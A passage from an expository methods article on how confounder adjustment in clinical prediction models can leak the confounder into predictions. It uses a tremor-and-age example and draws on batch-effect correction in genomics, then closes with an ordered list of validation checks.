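Most of these experiments used residuals, but subtracting θ̂A can leak in the same way. Suppose half the clinic's patients are older, and 80 per cent of the older patients and 20 per cent of the younger ones have severe disease. The probability of a tremor is 0.2, plus 0.4 if the disease is severe and 0.2 if the patient is older. A regression of tremor on age group and severity correctly estimates θ as 0.2, and the adjusted feature has four values:

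| | No tremor | Tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0 | 1 |
| Older | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A decision tree can again recover the age group. Its most accurate rule is to call every older patient severe and every younger patient mild, whether or not they have a tremor, so the adjustment would have made the model depend entirely on the confounder it was meant to remove. This rule is right for 80 per cent of patients, compared with 76 per cent for a rule based on the raw tremor. If the association between age and severity reversed, the tree would be right for 20 per cent and the raw-tremor rule for 64 per cent.

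The adjusted feature passes the partial correlation check because its average is 0.2 for mild disease and 0.6 for severe disease in both age groups. The tree's predictions fail the check because they are a copy of the age group. The clinic should therefore run the check on the predictions, not the inputs.

The leak occurs because, at fixed severity, subtracting θA makes an input independent of age only if age shifts the input's whole distribution without changing its shape. The clinic's symptom score meets this condition, but a yes-or-no symptom such as tremor can't. Even if age had no effect on tremor, chance would make θ̂ something like 0.01, which is enough to separate the groups.

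A linear model is safer but can still fail. It gives older and younger patients the same average prediction at each severity, but if the clinic calls a patient severe whenever the adjusted value exceeds 0.5, the clinic is using the raw tremor rule again.

In the ADHD study, which used real data, Hamdan and colleagues also fitted the regression to healthy people only, as Dukart and colleagues do to estimate a confounder's direct effect. The AUROC still rose, to 0.83, and with shuffled features it rose from 0.51 to 0.79. This suggests that subtracting the right amount on average doesn't prevent leakage. Chaibub Neto's argument for counterfactual inputs covers linear models, and he leaves nonlinear ones to further research.

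### The objection to using the outcome

The adjustment uses the outcome to estimate θ̂, so it may put some of the answer into the inputs. The same problem arises in genomics, where laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in batches, and the measurements differ between batches for technical reasons. Researchers often remove the batch differences before comparing groups of patients, which *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls a two-step method. To avoid removing real differences between groups, they include the group in the regression that estimates the batch effects, just as the clinic includes severity.

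Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that such methods can make group differences look more certain than they are. Every estimate of a batch effect contains some error, and subtracting the estimate shifts every sample in the batch by that error. If one group is mostly in one batch, the shared error looks like a difference between groups. A later test that treats the samples as independent then overstates the statistical significance of this difference.

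For two groups, the size of the problem can be calculated from the sample counts. A batch with a samples from one group and b from the other contributes ab/(a + b) to the effective sample size. Suppose one batch has 10 patients and 50 healthy people, and another has 50 patients and 10 healthy people. Each contributes 500/60 = 8.3, for a total of 16.7. A test that ignores the batches uses 60 × 60/120 = 30 instead, which overstates the test statistic F by a factor of 1.8 and raises the false positive rate from the intended 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Collecting ten times as many samples in the same proportions doesn't change the factor.

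Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two drugs. The two-step method found 2,011 genes whose activity differed between the drugs. Including the batch in the final analysis instead reduced that number to 11. In a less unbalanced dataset, the counts were 1,003 and 377.

The effective sample size is 1 − φ² times the apparent sample size, where φ is the correlation between batch and group. The correlation between age and severity at the clinic has the same effect, so a significance test on the adjusted training scores would also overstate significance.

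In prediction, unlike in these significance tests, the test patients' own labels can't enter their inputs because, as Chaibub Neto points out, the adjustment of a new case doesn't use that case's outcome.

This addresses the concern about leaking test labels, but errors in θ̂ can still make the predictions depend on age. For example, a feature may be pure noise. Because age and severity go together, if chance makes the estimated effect of severity too high, the estimated effect of age tends to be too low. The model then gives the feature a positive weight, and subtracting a negative multiple of age makes the feature rise with age. If the errors go the other way, the weight is negative and the feature falls with age. The prediction rises with age in both cases.

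One such feature does little harm, but the effects add up. Suppose there are n training patients and p independent noise features, and the model weights each adjusted feature by its covariance with severity. For large p, the squared correlation between prediction and age in new patients is approximately

R / (1 + R), where R = (p/n) × φ² / (1 − φ²)

With 1,000 patients, 1,000 features and a φ of 0.6, the predictions correlate at 0.6 with age and therefore at 0.36 with severity, although the features contain no information about either. In a population with the reversed association, the correlation with severity would be −0.36. Residuals don't have this linear leak, because the regression that produces them doesn't use the outcome. Chaibub Neto's simulations used ten inputs or fewer and at least 1,000 training cases, so the leak would barely show in them.

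Nygaard and colleagues mainly advise spreading the groups evenly over the batches when designing a study. For the clinic, this would mean recruiting more patients whose age and severity don't follow the usual association.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that can invalidate the others:

1. **Held-out fitting.** Estimate θ̂ and train the model on the training patients only, and repeat both steps in every split of a cross-validation. If the regression includes the test patients, their outcomes influence their own inputs.
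2. **Shuffled features.** Shuffle each feature among the patients, then rerun the adjustment and the training, preferably many times. An average AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the adjustment is supplying information. Ordinary shuffling missed the leak in the simulation with the narrow peak, but shuffling within each confounder group revealed it. That version preserves the confounding, so the comparison is between the shuffled results before and after adjustment. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule leakage out.
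3. **Partial correlations.** On test patients, correlate the predictions with each confounder at fixed outcome. Use ranks first, then distance correlation if the ranks show nothing. If the outcome has only a few values, look at each one separately.
4. **A reversed test set.** Before training, set aside cases that go against the usual association, as in the Parkinson's study, and compare the model's performance on them with its performance on ordinary test cases. A large drop suggests that the model still relies on the confounder. In the tremor example, the tree's accuracy would fall from 80 to 20 per cent. Reversing the association with age doesn't reverse the association with smoking or anything else the clinic failed to record, so testing for those requires patients from somewhere else.
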